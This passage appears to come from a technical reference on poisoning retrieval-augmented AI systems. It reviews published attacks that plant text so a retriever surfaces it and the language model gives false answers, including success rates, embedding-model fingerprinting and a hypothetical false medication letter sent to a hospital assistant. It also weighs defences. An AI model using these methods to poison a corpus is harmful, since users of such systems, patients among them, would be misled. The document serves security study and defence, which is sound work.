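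An attacker with vectors from a leaked database has more direct evidence of the embedding model than the system's answers provide. In *Identifying Embedding Models from Raw Numerical Values*, Xiao (2026) trained a small neural network to recognize a model from the digits of a single vector. The network chose among 68 combinations of model and task instruction, covering more than 25 models, and was right 87% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random guessing. Xiao's employer, Jina AI, sells embedding models, some of which were in the test.

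Most of the network's errors confused different instructions for the same model, so its accuracy at naming the model alone is probably above 87%. But it could not answer "unknown", so it would label a private model as a public one. Xiao reports results for one vector at a time. A leaked database would contain thousands of vectors from the same model, and combining their predictions should remove some of the errors.

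The network is most useful to someone who has vectors but not the texts they came from. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' paper has both, and could instead embed a few of the leaked texts with each candidate model and look for matching vectors. This would confirm any public or commercial model on the list, provided the attacker used the same settings as the operator.

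## How much does the attacker gain from knowing the model?

An attacker who knows which embedding model a retriever uses can tailor planted text to it. In some experiments, tailoring barely helped, because text that repeated the user's question did just as well. In others, text prepared without the model was never retrieved. Most of the difference between these results comes from what the planted text is about and how much the attacker knows about users' questions.

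### What the name gives access to

An attacker who knows which open-weight model the retriever uses can download its weights and compute gradients. The attacker can also embed public documents similar to those in the target collection and estimate where a text would rank before planting it.

An attacker who knows the name of an API-only model can embed chosen text with it but can't get gradients without training a copy. The search can still aim for the same target, the centroid of some sample questions, because computing it requires only their vectors. Given Chang and colleagues' success with this kind of access, the lack of gradients seems to slow the attack and raise its cost more than it reduces the chance of success, at least when each text targets one question.

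If a model was privately fine-tuned, an outsider can usually learn at most which public model it came from. Drafts scored on that public model should transfer better than drafts scored on an unrelated one.

### Measuring the gain

An attacker who doesn't know the model can either optimize on a wrong one or do without. If S is the attack's success rate in each case, the gain from knowing the model is

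$$\text{gain}=S_{\text{right}}-\max(S_{\text{wrong}},\,S_{\text{none}})$$

In Wang and colleagues' results on the bge model, documents optimized with the right model succeeded for 99% of questions. Those optimized with a wrong model succeeded for 80% to 87%, which was still better than using no model, so the gain from knowing the model is 12 to 19 percentage points. On Contriever, where the documents hardly needed optimizing, the gain is at most 2 points. The formula slightly understates the gain, because an attacker can't be sure in advance whether a wrong model will do better than none.

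### PoisonedRAG with and without the retriever

For a poisoning attack to work, the retriever has to find the planted text and the language model has to adopt its false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted text two parts. The first helps the retriever find the text. The second is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supports the false answer.

In Zou and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the retriever and uses the target question itself as the front part. In their white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's weights, starts from the same question, and uses gradients to replace words so that the whole text becomes more similar to the question. They also tested the false passage without any front part. The table shows how often the system gave the false answer with Contriever as the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 as the language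 model.

| Collection | False passage only | Question in front | Front part optimized on the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 57% | 91% | 90% |

Adding the question raised the attack's success rate by 28 points on Natural Questions and 34 on MS MARCO, and knowing the retriever did not raise it further. Zou and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven other language models. Across all 24 combinations of model and collection, the success rate averaged 94% both with and without knowledge of the retriever.

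Retrieval of the planted texts had little room to improve. The attacker planted five texts per question, and the system passed five passages to the language model. On Natural Questions, the planted texts took 96% of those places without the retriever's weights and 100% with them. Zou and colleagues suspect that replacing words slightly damages a text's meaning, and that an intact question helps persuade the language model. Both effects would offset the better retrieval.

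On ANCE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif found much harder to attack than Contriever, attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 95% of the time without the model's weights and 98% with them. Contriever's unusual weakness therefore doesn't explain the result.

### When more correct passages compete

The gain might be larger when the planted text faces stronger competition. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks, including both versions of PoisonedRAG, in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used Contriever to retrieve five passages for GPT-4o-mini. For each of five question collections, they also built two harder versions by adding passages that contain the correct answer. The table averages the success rates over the five collections.

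| Stored documents | PoisonedRAG without the retriever | PoisonedRAG with the weights | CorruptRAG-AK, without the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 76% | 94% |
| More correct passages | 23% | 24% | 55% |
| Many more correct passages | 6% | 10% | 25% |

Knowing the retriever helps the attacker a little in the hardest version. With 100 target questions per collection, the gap is about 17 questions out of 500, and part of it could be due to chance.

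The choice of attack matters far more than knowing the model. CorruptRAG-AK doesn't use the retriever and is designed to get the most out of each planted text. On the hardest version of Natural Questions, it had a lower retrieval score than PoisonedRAG with the retriever's weights (0.17 against 0.24) but succeeded four times as often (20% against 5%). An attacker in this situation would gain more from writing more persuasive text than from learning the model's name.

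### When optimizing makes the attack worse

*RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026) made the attack harder by planting only one or three texts while the system passed ten passages to its language model. It compared PoisonedRAG's simple version, which puts the question in front of the planted text, with a version optimized on Contriever.

Both versions were run on two retrieval pipelines, each with a reranker. The simpler one used Contriever. The complex one merged the results of two other embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and bge-m3, so Contriever was the wrong model for it. The table averages the results over four language models and three collections.

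| Retrieval pipeline | Texts planted | Question in front | Optimized on Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever and reranker | 3 | 56% | 53% |
| Contriever and reranker | 1 | 37% | 33% |
| Two other models and reranker | 1 | 36% | 30% |

On Natural Questions with the language model GLM4-9B, optimizing on the wrong retriever lowered the attack's success rate in the complex pipeline from 29% to 22%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate's gradients not matching the real system, and to word changes that leave grammatical and semantic flaws, which make the language model less likely to rely on the text.

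The results from the simpler pipeline suggest that the second reason matters more. That pipeline used Contriever as its embedding model, yet optimizing on Contriever still lowered the success rate from 35% to 28%. The reranker may have contributed by ranking the damaged text lower. Optimizing helped in a few cases, including two of the 12 comparisons in the complex pipeline, both on HotpotQA.

Both research teams used HotFlip, an older word-replacement method whose weakness could hide the value of knowing the model. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on E5, text that repeated the question reached the top 10 for 59% of questions. An older HotFlip attack with full access to the weights reached the top 10 for 35%, and GASLITE did so for 100%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the older attack's poor results mainly to the way it handled word fragments. It optimized a sequence of fragments that often changed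 when the sequence was saved as text and the model split it again. GASLITE discards such sequences as it searches.

Feedback from the system can help more than knowledge of the retriever. Xi and colleagues' attack trains a small language model to write planted texts, rewarding it when the target system gives the false answer. In the complex pipeline, this succeeded 74% of the time on average, about twice as often as putting the question in front. A simpler version, which tells a language model whether its last attempt worked and asks for another, reached 53% on three of the language models, compared with 40% without feedback. *RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, estimates that the training typically takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting a text and querying the system, which a blind attacker can't do.

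### When the attacker can't predict the questions

An attacker who wants a passage retrieved for many unforeseen questions can't repeat them all in it, so the attacker relies more on wording tailored to the model. Knowing the model should therefore help more when the questions are harder to predict.

For each of Ben-Tov and Sharif's three levels of attacker knowledge, the table compares text that repeats known or sample questions, which requires no model, with text that GASLITE optimized on the model the retriever uses. Each value is how often planted text reached the top 10 results, as a median across nine embedding models.

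| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Repeated questions | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 57% | 100% |
| The subject | 1 | 0% | 29% |
| Almost nothing | 100 | 0% | 9.5% |

The check supports only part of the prediction. In the last two rows, the attack fails on most embedding models unless the attacker knows the model. But the gain in percentage points is smaller than in the first row, because even an attacker with the weights can't cover questions that vary widely. The gain seems to be largest for an attacker who knows the subject and can plant several passages. With ten passages, GASLITE's median was 61%, while repeating questions still failed on nearly every model.

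The gain in the first row is also much larger than in PoisonedRAG, although the attacker knows the exact question in both cases. PoisonedRAG planted false answers to the question, while Ben-Tov and Sharif planted hostile statements unrelated to it. On MiniLM, the average similarity between these statements and the question was only 0.02. Repeating the question in the planted text raised this to 0.62, which was often too low to reach the top 10, and GASLITE raised it to 0.97. Knowing the question therefore makes up for not knowing the model only if the planted message is relevant to the question.

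A relevant message isn't always enough either. In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif advertised an invented phone brand to people asking which phone to buy. They added 200 passages promoting real brands to a collection of 8.8 million, so the advertisement had to compete with passages that answered the questions directly. The attacker knew what users would ask about but not their exact questions. On E5, ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top 10. Ten copies that GASLITE had extended reached it for 76% of new questions, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone.

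An attacker who wants to make a system less accurate in general, rather than make it give a particular false answer, may not need to know the model. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) assumed such an attacker, who doesn't know the questions, the retriever or the full contents of the corpus. The attacker only sees which outside websites the system cites, and can publish on some of them.

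The attacker copies documents from those sites and has a language model break each one into simple statements about how two things are related. The attack negates the relations and shuffles the names, and the language model writes a new document from the altered statements. The false document keeps much of the original vocabulary, so it should rank well for many of the same questions.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the retriever. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by nearly 21% with Contriever but by only 2% to 4% with ANCE, BM25 and a bge model. On Natural Questions, it fell by about 10% with BM25 and by 2% to 5% with the others.

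Choi and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and Perplexity without knowing how either retrieves documents. For invented people, whose only biographies the researchers had written, the systems used the false documents in 99% of cases. Accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on ChatGPT and to 35% on Perplexity. For rare species, which already had genuine pages, accuracy fell only to 85% on both. The attacker knew equally little about the retriever both times, so the lack of genuine pages probably mattered more.

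### What the attacker still doesn't know

An attacker who identifies the embedding model still doesn't know how the operator splits documents, whether the system uses a reranker or keyword search, which other passages will compete for retrieval, what users will ask, or which language model will answer. The experiments above varied some of these much more thoroughly than others.

**Chunking.** Most of these tests planted text as a ready-made passage, so the system couldn't split it or merge it with other text. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried a more realistic case in Open WebUI. They inserted ten passages crafted for MiniLM at random positions in the first Harry Potter book and let the application chunk the text with its default settings. The planted text reached the top three results for 65% of 20 questions, compared with 5% for the same hostile message without optimization, and turned 35% of the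 answers against Harry Potter. They didn't test other chunk sizes.

**Reranking and keyword search.** Xi and colleagues used a reranker in both pipelines, so their results don't show its effect. Choi and colleagues compared BM25 with embedding models but didn't combine them. They also trained a reranker on examples of their own false documents, which preserved the system's accuracy, but an attacker who writes differently might do better against it. Qian's tests are more informative. Rerankers and hybrid search both reduced the attack's success.

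Zhang and colleagues varied the competing passages most directly, and found that adding correct passages weakened the attacks far more than hiding the retriever from the attacker did. An attacker can estimate this competition in a public corpus but not in a company's private files.

**Users' questions.** Two of the studies tested systems that rewrite users' questions before retrieval. Zhang and colleagues' system rewrote each question using the earlier conversation, and the attacks became less effective. When Xi and colleagues rewrote single questions, the success of PoisonedRAG's simple version changed by at most 6 points on any of three collections. An attacker who predicts a question correctly may therefore still not know what text the retriever will receive, especially in a long conversation.

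The researchers varied the answering model more than any other part of the system. Zou and colleagues tested eight language models, and Zhang and colleagues tested ten, of which Claude resisted the attacks best. The answering model's importance is clearest in the two studies' results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. When the attacker lacked the retriever's weights, the planted texts took about 96% of the retrieved places in both studies, yet the system gave the false answer to 97% of questions in one and 62% in the other. Zhang and colleagues think different language model settings are the likely cause. If so, even perfect knowledge of the retriever could have closed very little of the 35-point gap.

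## Should these attacks be called white-box, gray-box or black-box?

Researchers use the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box so loosely that two attackers with the same access can get different labels. This makes published success rates hard to apply, because a rate measured with full access to the retriever may be far too high for an attacker who has never seen it. But if outsiders can usually guess or identify the embedding model, one could argue for treating it as known in every case and calling all of these attacks "effectively white-box".

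### Two sets of definitions

NIST defines the three labels in the current (March 2025) edition of NIST AI 100-2, its guide to attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all", but may be able to query the model. Gray-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's parameters but not its training data.

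Most attacks on retrievers are gray-box under a strict reading of these definitions. Ben-Tov and Sharif call their attack white-box, but their attacker has only the retriever's weights and can't read the stored documents. If those documents count as part of the system, the attacker knows only part of it.

NIST also lists what attackers can do separately from what they know. These capabilities include query access and resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the system will read. Corpus poisoning needs only resource control. But NIST describes black-box attackers as using the system's normal interfaces, which a blind attacker cannot do, so even the weakest of the three labels fits a blind attacker poorly.

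Song and Raghunathan define white-box and black-box access to embedding models. White-box access reveals the architecture and all parameters. Black-box access "allows anyone to compute Φ(x) for x of their choice", where Φ is the embedding model and x is a text. They study attackers who obtain the vectors of private messages and try to recover the words. Their threat model therefore includes the embedding model, its training data, the vectors and some extra data the attacker holds, but no document collection, ranking or chatbot.

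Their definition concerns access to a model rather than to a system that uses it. Suppose a company's assistant runs on text-embedding-3-small. A stranger who knows this and has an OpenAI account has black-box access to the embedding model, even if they have never used the assistant. An employee who asks the assistant questions all day does not have that access, because the assistant returns only written answers and never a vector. If "black-box access" instead means access to the deployed system, the employee has it and the stranger doesn't.

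### How papers on poisoning use the labels

The table compares the labels in four papers with what each attacker can actually do.

| Paper | Label | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | White-box | The retriever's weights. Can add passages but not read the corpus. |
| Wang and colleagues, main tests | White-box for both models, gray-box for the corpus | The weights of the retriever and the language model. Can add documents and see the top results. |
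| Wang and colleagues, transfer | Gray-box | The weights of a surrogate. Can add finished documents. |
| Qian, transfer | "Limited-access black-box" | The weights of a surrogate. Can add finished documents. |
| Song and colleagues | "Decision-based black-box" | Can query the system, see which documents it retrieves, read the corpus, train a surrogate and add documents. |

Wang and colleagues use a different label from Qian for the same kind of access. In both cases, the attacker prepares a document using a surrogate retriever and plants it in a system that uses a different one. Qian declines to call this fully black-box because elsewhere that term often means that the attacker keeps adjusting the text in response to the target's behavior, which Qian's attacker can't do.

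Song and colleagues' attacker and Qian's are both called black-box, but Song's has much more to work with. It even uses the target system's own language model, along with the surrogate, to train the attack. The term "decision-based" comes from research on classifiers, where NIST uses it for attackers who see only the final label. A list of retrieved documents contains far more information than a label. A label from 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits, while a set of three documents from a collection of 8.8 million can carry about 67.

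Other papers use "black-box" even more loosely. Raelijohn and colleagues call their setting black-box because the attacker sees the retrieved documents without their order or scores, but this attacker also has a copy of the whole corpus. Qian's list of black-box attacks includes CorruptRAG, which doesn't use the retriever, and Xi and colleagues' RIPRAG, which typically needs hundreds to thousands of rounds of feedback from the target.

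Wang and colleagues handle this better by labelling the models and the corpus separately. They call corpus access gray-box because the attacker can add documents but can't change or delete existing ones. Their method also uses the documents retrieved for the target question, which they consider realistic because many RAG systems cite their sources. For attackers who can't see those documents, they tested the method with made-up ones.

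### Splitting knowledge into dimensions

Research on image classifiers had the same problem with labels. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by the attacker's access instead of by method. They asked whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much information each reply contains, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They also noted whether the attacker starts from a pretrained model.

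Their category without queries closely matches the blind attacker. Their example is someone who writes malware to get past a company's detector but can't test it on that detector first. They consider this the hardest setting because the attacker gets no feedback.

Suya and colleagues found that sorting attacks this way changed some conclusions. Some papers had claimed that a new attack beat an older one, but had tested the older one with less access. In one case, the claimed advantage disappeared when Suya and colleagues gave the older attack a surrogate model as well as its queries. Comparing two "black-box" corpus-poisoning attacks risks the same mistake when only one of them gets feedback.

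They also found that more information doesn't always lead to a better attack. Their attack for systems that return a confidence score with the predicted label clearly beat the best earlier attack of this kind, but mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses only the label. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they tested RAG systems. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded more often without access to the retriever than PoisonedRAG did with the retriever's weights. So we can't assume that a white-box attack is more dangerous than a black-box one.

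Suya and colleagues' categories don't transfer perfectly to retrieval. The attacks they survey use pretrained models that resemble the target to some degree, but in retrieval the pretrained model may be the target itself. A blind attacker who downloads MiniLM may have the hidden retriever's exact weights, and therefore everything needed for a white-box attack on it except the knowledge that the model is the right one.

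### The case for treating the retriever as known

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing the system takes much longer, and anyone who uses it could leak how it works. An embedding model is more like the system than the key. Developers, contractors and vendors may know which model a company uses, and replacing it means embedding the whole corpus again.

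Garra and colleagues similarly advise designers not to treat the model's identity as a secret. Public defaults make it easy to guess, and fingerprinting can often confirm it. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, point out that companies offering machine learning as a service usually publish manuals for their models, which attackers can use even in a black-box setting.

Ben-Tov and Sharif give several more reasons for assuming white-box access. When they wrote, seven of the ten best-performing retrievers were open. The weights of a closed model can leak, or an attacker may be able to extract a copy. They also wanted to measure how retrievers behave in the worst case, which weaker attacks would not reveal. NIST gives the same reason for studying white-box attacks. It also warns that researchers have repeatedly published defenses after testing them against weak attackers, and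 that stronger attacks then broke those defenses. A defense that works only while the attacker doesn't know the embedding model could likewise fail after one leak.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't support this argument, because it is a rule about what designers should assume, not evidence of what any particular enemy knows. A bank should design its vault as if burglars had the plans, even if no burglar has them.

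The comparison with ciphers also fails because an ordinary retriever has no key. A good cipher remains secure after its designers publish it. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography. Planted text often succeeds against a retriever whose weights are public. Supporters of the principle could fairly reply that this makes testing with a known model more important, since secrecy may be the only thing protecting the system.

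### The case against calling the attacks white-box

Even a likely guess can be wrong, and a wrong guess lowers the success rate of some attacks more than others. The table shows this for two attacks prepared on Contriever. It gives the success rate an attacker should expect if the guess is right 30% or 95% of the time, based on the published rates for Contriever itself and the average for other models. The 30% is the leading model's share in the invented market used earlier. The 95% is roughly how often Garra and colleagues' method would name the right model in Open WebUI if the attacker's list covered 80% of systems.

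| Attack | Right model | Wrong model | Guess right 30% of the time | Guess right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian, top 10 | 85% | 65% | 71% | 84% |
| Shao and colleagues, top 50 | 69% | 4% | 24% | 66% |

Shao and colleagues' attack has a white-box success rate nearly three times what a blind attacker with a 30% chance of guessing the embedding model could expect. That rate is only three percentage points higher than what an attacker who has fingerprinted the system could expect. Qian's attack starts from relevant text, and its success depends much less on guessing the right model. Contriever's unusual weakness may also explain part of the gap between right and wrong guesses.

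White-box rates can overstate the risk even more when we measure the system's answers. Qian prepared documents using Contriever. The language model endorsed the false answer for 57.5% of questions when the system also used Contriever, and for an average of 39.3% on five other retrieval systems. The rate on Cohere's embed-v3 was 34.6%.

A simpler objection is that knowing a model's name doesn't always give an attacker its weights. The term "effectively white-box" is therefore wrong for API-only models, including the most requested one on OpenRouter, and for every private model, even if the attacker knows exactly which model is in use.

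One reply is that Chang and colleagues' results suggest an attacker who targets one question at a time may do nearly as well with a commercial model's vectors as with its weights. It doesn't apply to private models, and it supports a label other than white-box, since the attacker never sees inside the model.

Supporters of the white-box label can also point out that operators can't choose their attackers. A company may expect attacks only from strangers who send it email, but a disgruntled employee can query the assistant and identify the model. A test that leaves out this stronger attacker will miss some successful attacks.

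A worst-case test gives an upper limit on attackers' success and doesn't predict what most attackers will do. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images, rather than optimizing the pages against a model. If people who poison document collections behave the same way, most of them will just write something relevant. The study is from another field, so it is only weak evidence about RAG, but it is a reason not to treat laboratory success rates as forecasts.

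Both sides have a point, but they use the label for different purposes. An operator testing a system should assume that the attacker knows the embedding model, because wrongly assuming otherwise could do serious damage. A researcher describing what an attacker could achieve should say how the attacker learned the model's name and what that name gave access to. A single label can't serve both purposes, and calling an attack "effectively white-box" makes a testing assumption sound like a fact about the attacker.

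### A label for each component

A better label would describe each kind of access separately. The scheme below is this reference's synthesis, not a published standard. It extends Wang and colleagues' idea of labelling components and takes its levels of feedback from Suya and colleagues.

| Component | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Model name | Given, guessed, inferred or unknown |
| Weights | The target model's, a related model's or none |
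| Embedding access | Whether the attacker can embed chosen text with the target model |
| System queries | None, answers only, unordered passages or ranked passages |
| Corpus | What the attacker can read and what the attacker can add |

The name is "given" if the operator has disclosed it or the experimenter supplies it to the attacker. It is "guessed" if the attacker relies on popularity or a tool's default, and "inferred" if the attacker worked it out from the system's behavior or from leaked vectors. A guessed or inferred name should include an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The entries for weights and embedding access then depend on that estimate. For example, a blind attacker may have downloaded MiniLM without knowing whether it is the right model.

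The scheme separates attackers that the usual labels group together. For example, Zou and colleagues' attacker and Chang and colleagues' attacker are both called "black-box", and neither has the weights, queries the system or reads the corpus. They differ only in the first and third rows, because Chang and colleagues' attacker is given the model's name and has full embedding access, while Zou and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the name and has no embedding access.

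The scheme leaves out the attacker's knowledge of users' questions, which can matter more than knowledge of the model. It also leaves out the number of planted texts and the definition of success, which can change the results a great deal. Qian retested earlier attacks on Contriever with one planted document per question and had GPT-4 judge whether the system endorsed the false answer. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 48.2% of the time, compared with the 97% they had published for five documents and a simpler check. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack fell from nearly 100% to 62.8%. A paper would need to report these details alongside the label.

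### Three invented deployments

The following table applies the scheme to three systems, each with one outside attacker. All the details are invented.

| Component | Shop's support bot | Travel research service | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Guessed (70%), then inferred (98%) | Guessed from three candidates | Unknown |
| Weights | The target model's, if the guess is right | None | None |
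| Embedding access | Yes, if the guess is right | Yes, with all three candidates | No |
| System queries | Answers only | None | None |
| Corpus | Can read help pages and add reviews | Can read most websites and add pages | Can add letters but read nothing |

A shop runs its customer support bot on Open WebUI and keeps the default embedding model, MiniLM. The bot answers from help pages and customer reviews. The attacker is a customer who learns from a job advertisement that the shop uses Open WebUI, and who believes that 70% of its operators keep the default. The attacker can already download MiniLM's weights, but so far is only guessing that the shop uses it.

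The customer can also chat with the bot, and uses a fingerprinting test to check the guess. Suppose the test says "MiniLM" for 95% of systems that run it and 5% of systems that don't. After a positive result, the probability of MiniLM is

$$\frac{0.70\times 0.95}{0.70\times 0.95+0.30\times 0.05}\approx 98\%$$

After a negative result, it would be about 11%. The attacker's label can therefore change during an attack. After a positive result, published white-box results for MiniLM are a good guide to this attacker's chances, which may still be low because MiniLM is one of the harder models to attack.

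A subscription service answers questions using public travel websites. Its privacy policy says OpenAI processes the service's text for search, but doesn't name a model. The attacker runs a travel website that the service reads, and has no subscription. We assume the service uses one of three OpenAI models: text-embedding-ada-002, text-embedding-3-small or text-embedding-3-large.

The attacker can embed each draft with all three models and keep the one that scores well on all of them. Since the competing websites are public, the attacker can embed those too and estimate whether the draft would outrank them. Most papers would call this attacker black-box, and the attacker does lack both the weights and any way to query the service. But the label leaves out the attacker's ability to calculate the planted text's similarity to an expected question under the right model. If the service later published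 the model's name, the attacker could stop testing the other two but would gain no new kind of access.

The scheme doesn't record what the attacker knows about chunking or reranking, which would need their own entries in a detailed security review.

A hospital fine-tunes an open embedding model on its clinical notes and runs it on its own servers. The staff's assistant uses the model to search treatment guidelines and letters from other clinics. The attacker can send the hospital a letter but can't use the assistant. This attacker has less access than Song and Raghunathan's black-box attacker, because nobody outside the hospital can embed text with the model.

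Suppose a hospital engineer mentions at a conference that the team started from bge-m3. The attacker can now download the original model's weights, so the entry for weights changes to "a related model's". The attacker can't measure how much this helps. A staff member attacking the system could send it questions and might identify the model's family, but to optimize text on the actual model, they would still need to steal its weights or get access to the embedding server.

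The outside attacker might not need any of this. Most competent retrievers would rank a letter about a particular patient highly for questions about that patient. A false statement in the letter about the patient's medication could therefore reach the language model, even though this attacker has less access than in either of the other two cases.

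## Does hiding or changing the embedding model protect a system?

An operator can make the embedding model harder to identify or run one that attackers haven't prepared for. Fingerprinting works best when attackers can see the retrieved passages, so the most direct way to hide the model is to show fewer passages or none.

### Dropping passages below a similarity threshold

A retriever normally returns its top k passages even if none of them is relevant, so attackers can fingerprint it with random strings. Raelijohn and colleagues tested a defense that discards every passage whose similarity to the question falls below a fixed threshold. The table shows how many of their 7,433 generated questions could each still be used alone to tell all 13 models apart. It also shows recall at 1,000, the share of relevant passages that a model still finds in its top 1,000 results.

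| Minimum similarity | Separating questions, k = 3 | Separating questions, k = 5 | Recall, MiniLM | Recall, e5-large-v2 | Recall, LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 4,547 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 4,545 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 580 | 2,244 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 721 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 35 | 0.39 | 0.98 | under 0.01 |

Random strings, instructions and questions about the system stopped working sooner than ordinary questions. At a threshold of 0.50, none of these 33 inputs could tell all the models apart, presumably because several models returned nothing.

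The counts probably overstate the protection. A question counts only if it separates all 13 models, so it is excluded if two models return nothing, even if it distinguishes the other 11. An attacker could combine several such questions.

One threshold can't suit every model because different models' similarity scores fall in different ranges. The unrelated hostile statements that Ben-Tov and Sharif planted had an average similarity of 0.02 with the target question on MiniLM but 0.69 on E5. A threshold of 0.60 therefore removes nearly all unrelated text on MiniLM and almost none on E5. Even a threshold of 0.75 kept an average of 998.6 of the 1,000 results from e5-large-v2. That didn't reduce recall, but the threshold would rarely change the top three passages, so it would do little to hide the model.

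Recall at 1,000 is a stricter test than necessary for a RAG system that gives its language model only three passages. Raelijohn and colleagues also scored how high the first relevant passage ranked within the top 10. On MiniLM, this score fell only from 0.305 to 0.300 at a threshold of 0.60, but it fell to 0.209 at 0.75. An operator running MiniLM could probably use 0.60, while one running E5 would have to look for a useful value above 0.75.

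A threshold does little against planted text that has been optimized for a known question. On MiniLM, Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimized passages would pass every threshold in the table. A threshold of 0.75 on MiniLM would also discard more than half of the relevant passages, leaving the planted one with less competition. It would, however, stop most text that merely repeats the question.

### Withholding the passages

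An application can block Raelijohn and colleagues' attack by hiding the retrieved passages and showing only the answer, but they point out that users can then no longer check where the information came from. This also makes users less likely to notice a planted source.

Hiding the retrieved passages gives the operator only partial protection, since Garra and colleagues could usually identify the model from answers alone. It does force an attacker to ask 190 strange questions instead of 20 ordinary ones, so the operator is more likely to notice the attack. That may be worthwhile for an internal tool whose users rarely check sources, but not for a medical or legal service. Such a service could instead list its sources in random order, which barely inconveniences users and removes the information that made identification easiest.

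Raelijohn and colleagues also suggest adding random or synthetic documents to the results. One extra document would prevent an exact match. It might also disrupt Garra and colleagues' test, which checks whether the whole answer is about the attacker's chosen subject. But the language model would also receive the extra document, and Raelijohn and colleagues cite evidence that irrelevant documents can make answers worse.

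### Rotating the vectors

An operator might try to turn a public model into a private one by multiplying every vector by a secret orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the whole space without changing any length or angle. If q and p are the vectors of a question and a passage, then

$$\cos(Rq,Rp)=\frac{q^{\top}R^{\top}R\,p}{\lVert Rq\rVert\,\lVert Rp\rVert}=\frac{q^{\top}p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\cos(q,p)$$

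because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Take a question at (1, 0) and a planted passage at (0.96, 0.28), which score 0.96. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−0.28, 0.96), and they still score 0.96. Every other pair keeps its score too, so the ranking is exactly the same.

The attacker doesn't need to know R, because they supply text, which the system embeds and rotates along with everything else. Fingerprinting based on retrieved passages or answers also works as before.

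Rotation can still make leaked vectors harder to use, but not by much. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) studied systems that group documents by access rules and apply a different secret transformation to each group's vectors. An attacker who obtained a few hundred of a group's original vectors and their transformed versions could recover the group's other original vectors.

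The transformations did keep the groups apart. A question rotated for one group no longer matches documents rotated for another, so a planted document might reach only users with access to its group, but Nouyep and colleagues didn't study planted documents. This benefit comes from separating the groups, which ordinary access filters can also do, rather than from hiding the embedding model.

### Fine-tuning or replacing the model

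Unlike rotation, fine-tuning changes the similarity scores, so it can change which passages rank highest. But the change may be too small to protect a system, since crafted passages transferred between Contriever and its fine-tuned version. We don't know of a test on a company's private version of a popular model.

An operator can also fine-tune a model to resist poisoning. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained MiniLM on questions, each paired with a correct passage and a version of that passage falsified by a language model. The training pushed the correct passage's similarity to the question at least 0.2 above that of the false one. In a test with 10% poisoned data, the attack still succeeded for 7.2% of questions.

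The test used the same kinds of false passages as the training, and Kumar and colleagues excluded gradient-based attacks. The result therefore shows that a retriever can learn to rank some false statements lower, but not that it resists text optimized for the original MiniLM. For optimized text, *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that training on adversarial documents reduced attack success without harming retrieval.

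Switching to a more resistant model can help even if the attacker knows about the switch, since Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack succeeded far less often on some models than on others. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also found large differences between retrievers, but they varied with the document collection and the number of planted documents, so an operator should test candidate models on documents like its own.

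Changing the embedding model may also stop text that an attacker has already planted from working, if that text was designed for the old model. It probably won't stop planted text that is simply relevant to the question. The operator also has to embed the whole corpus again.

### Combining retrievers

A system can use several retrievers and merge their results. Passing on the best passages from each retriever gives an attacker several chances to succeed, while averaging the retrievers' scores requires a passage to do well on all of them.

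Merging two embedding models offers little protection against attack text that begins with the question. PoisonedRAG's simple version did about as well against Xi and colleagues' pipeline with two embedding models as against one that used only Contriever.

Adding keyword search changes more, because it scores passages by the exact words they share with the question. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined the two kinds of search as

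$$\text{score}=\alpha\,v+(1-\alpha)\,b$$

where v is the embedding score, b is the keyword score from BM25, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question. Suppose α is 0.5. A crafted passage that scores 1.0 on embeddings but 0.1 on keywords gets 0.55, and an honest passage with 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.75. The crafted passage would have won on embeddings alone. But a planted passage that repeats the question might score 0.9 and 1.0, for a total of 0.95.

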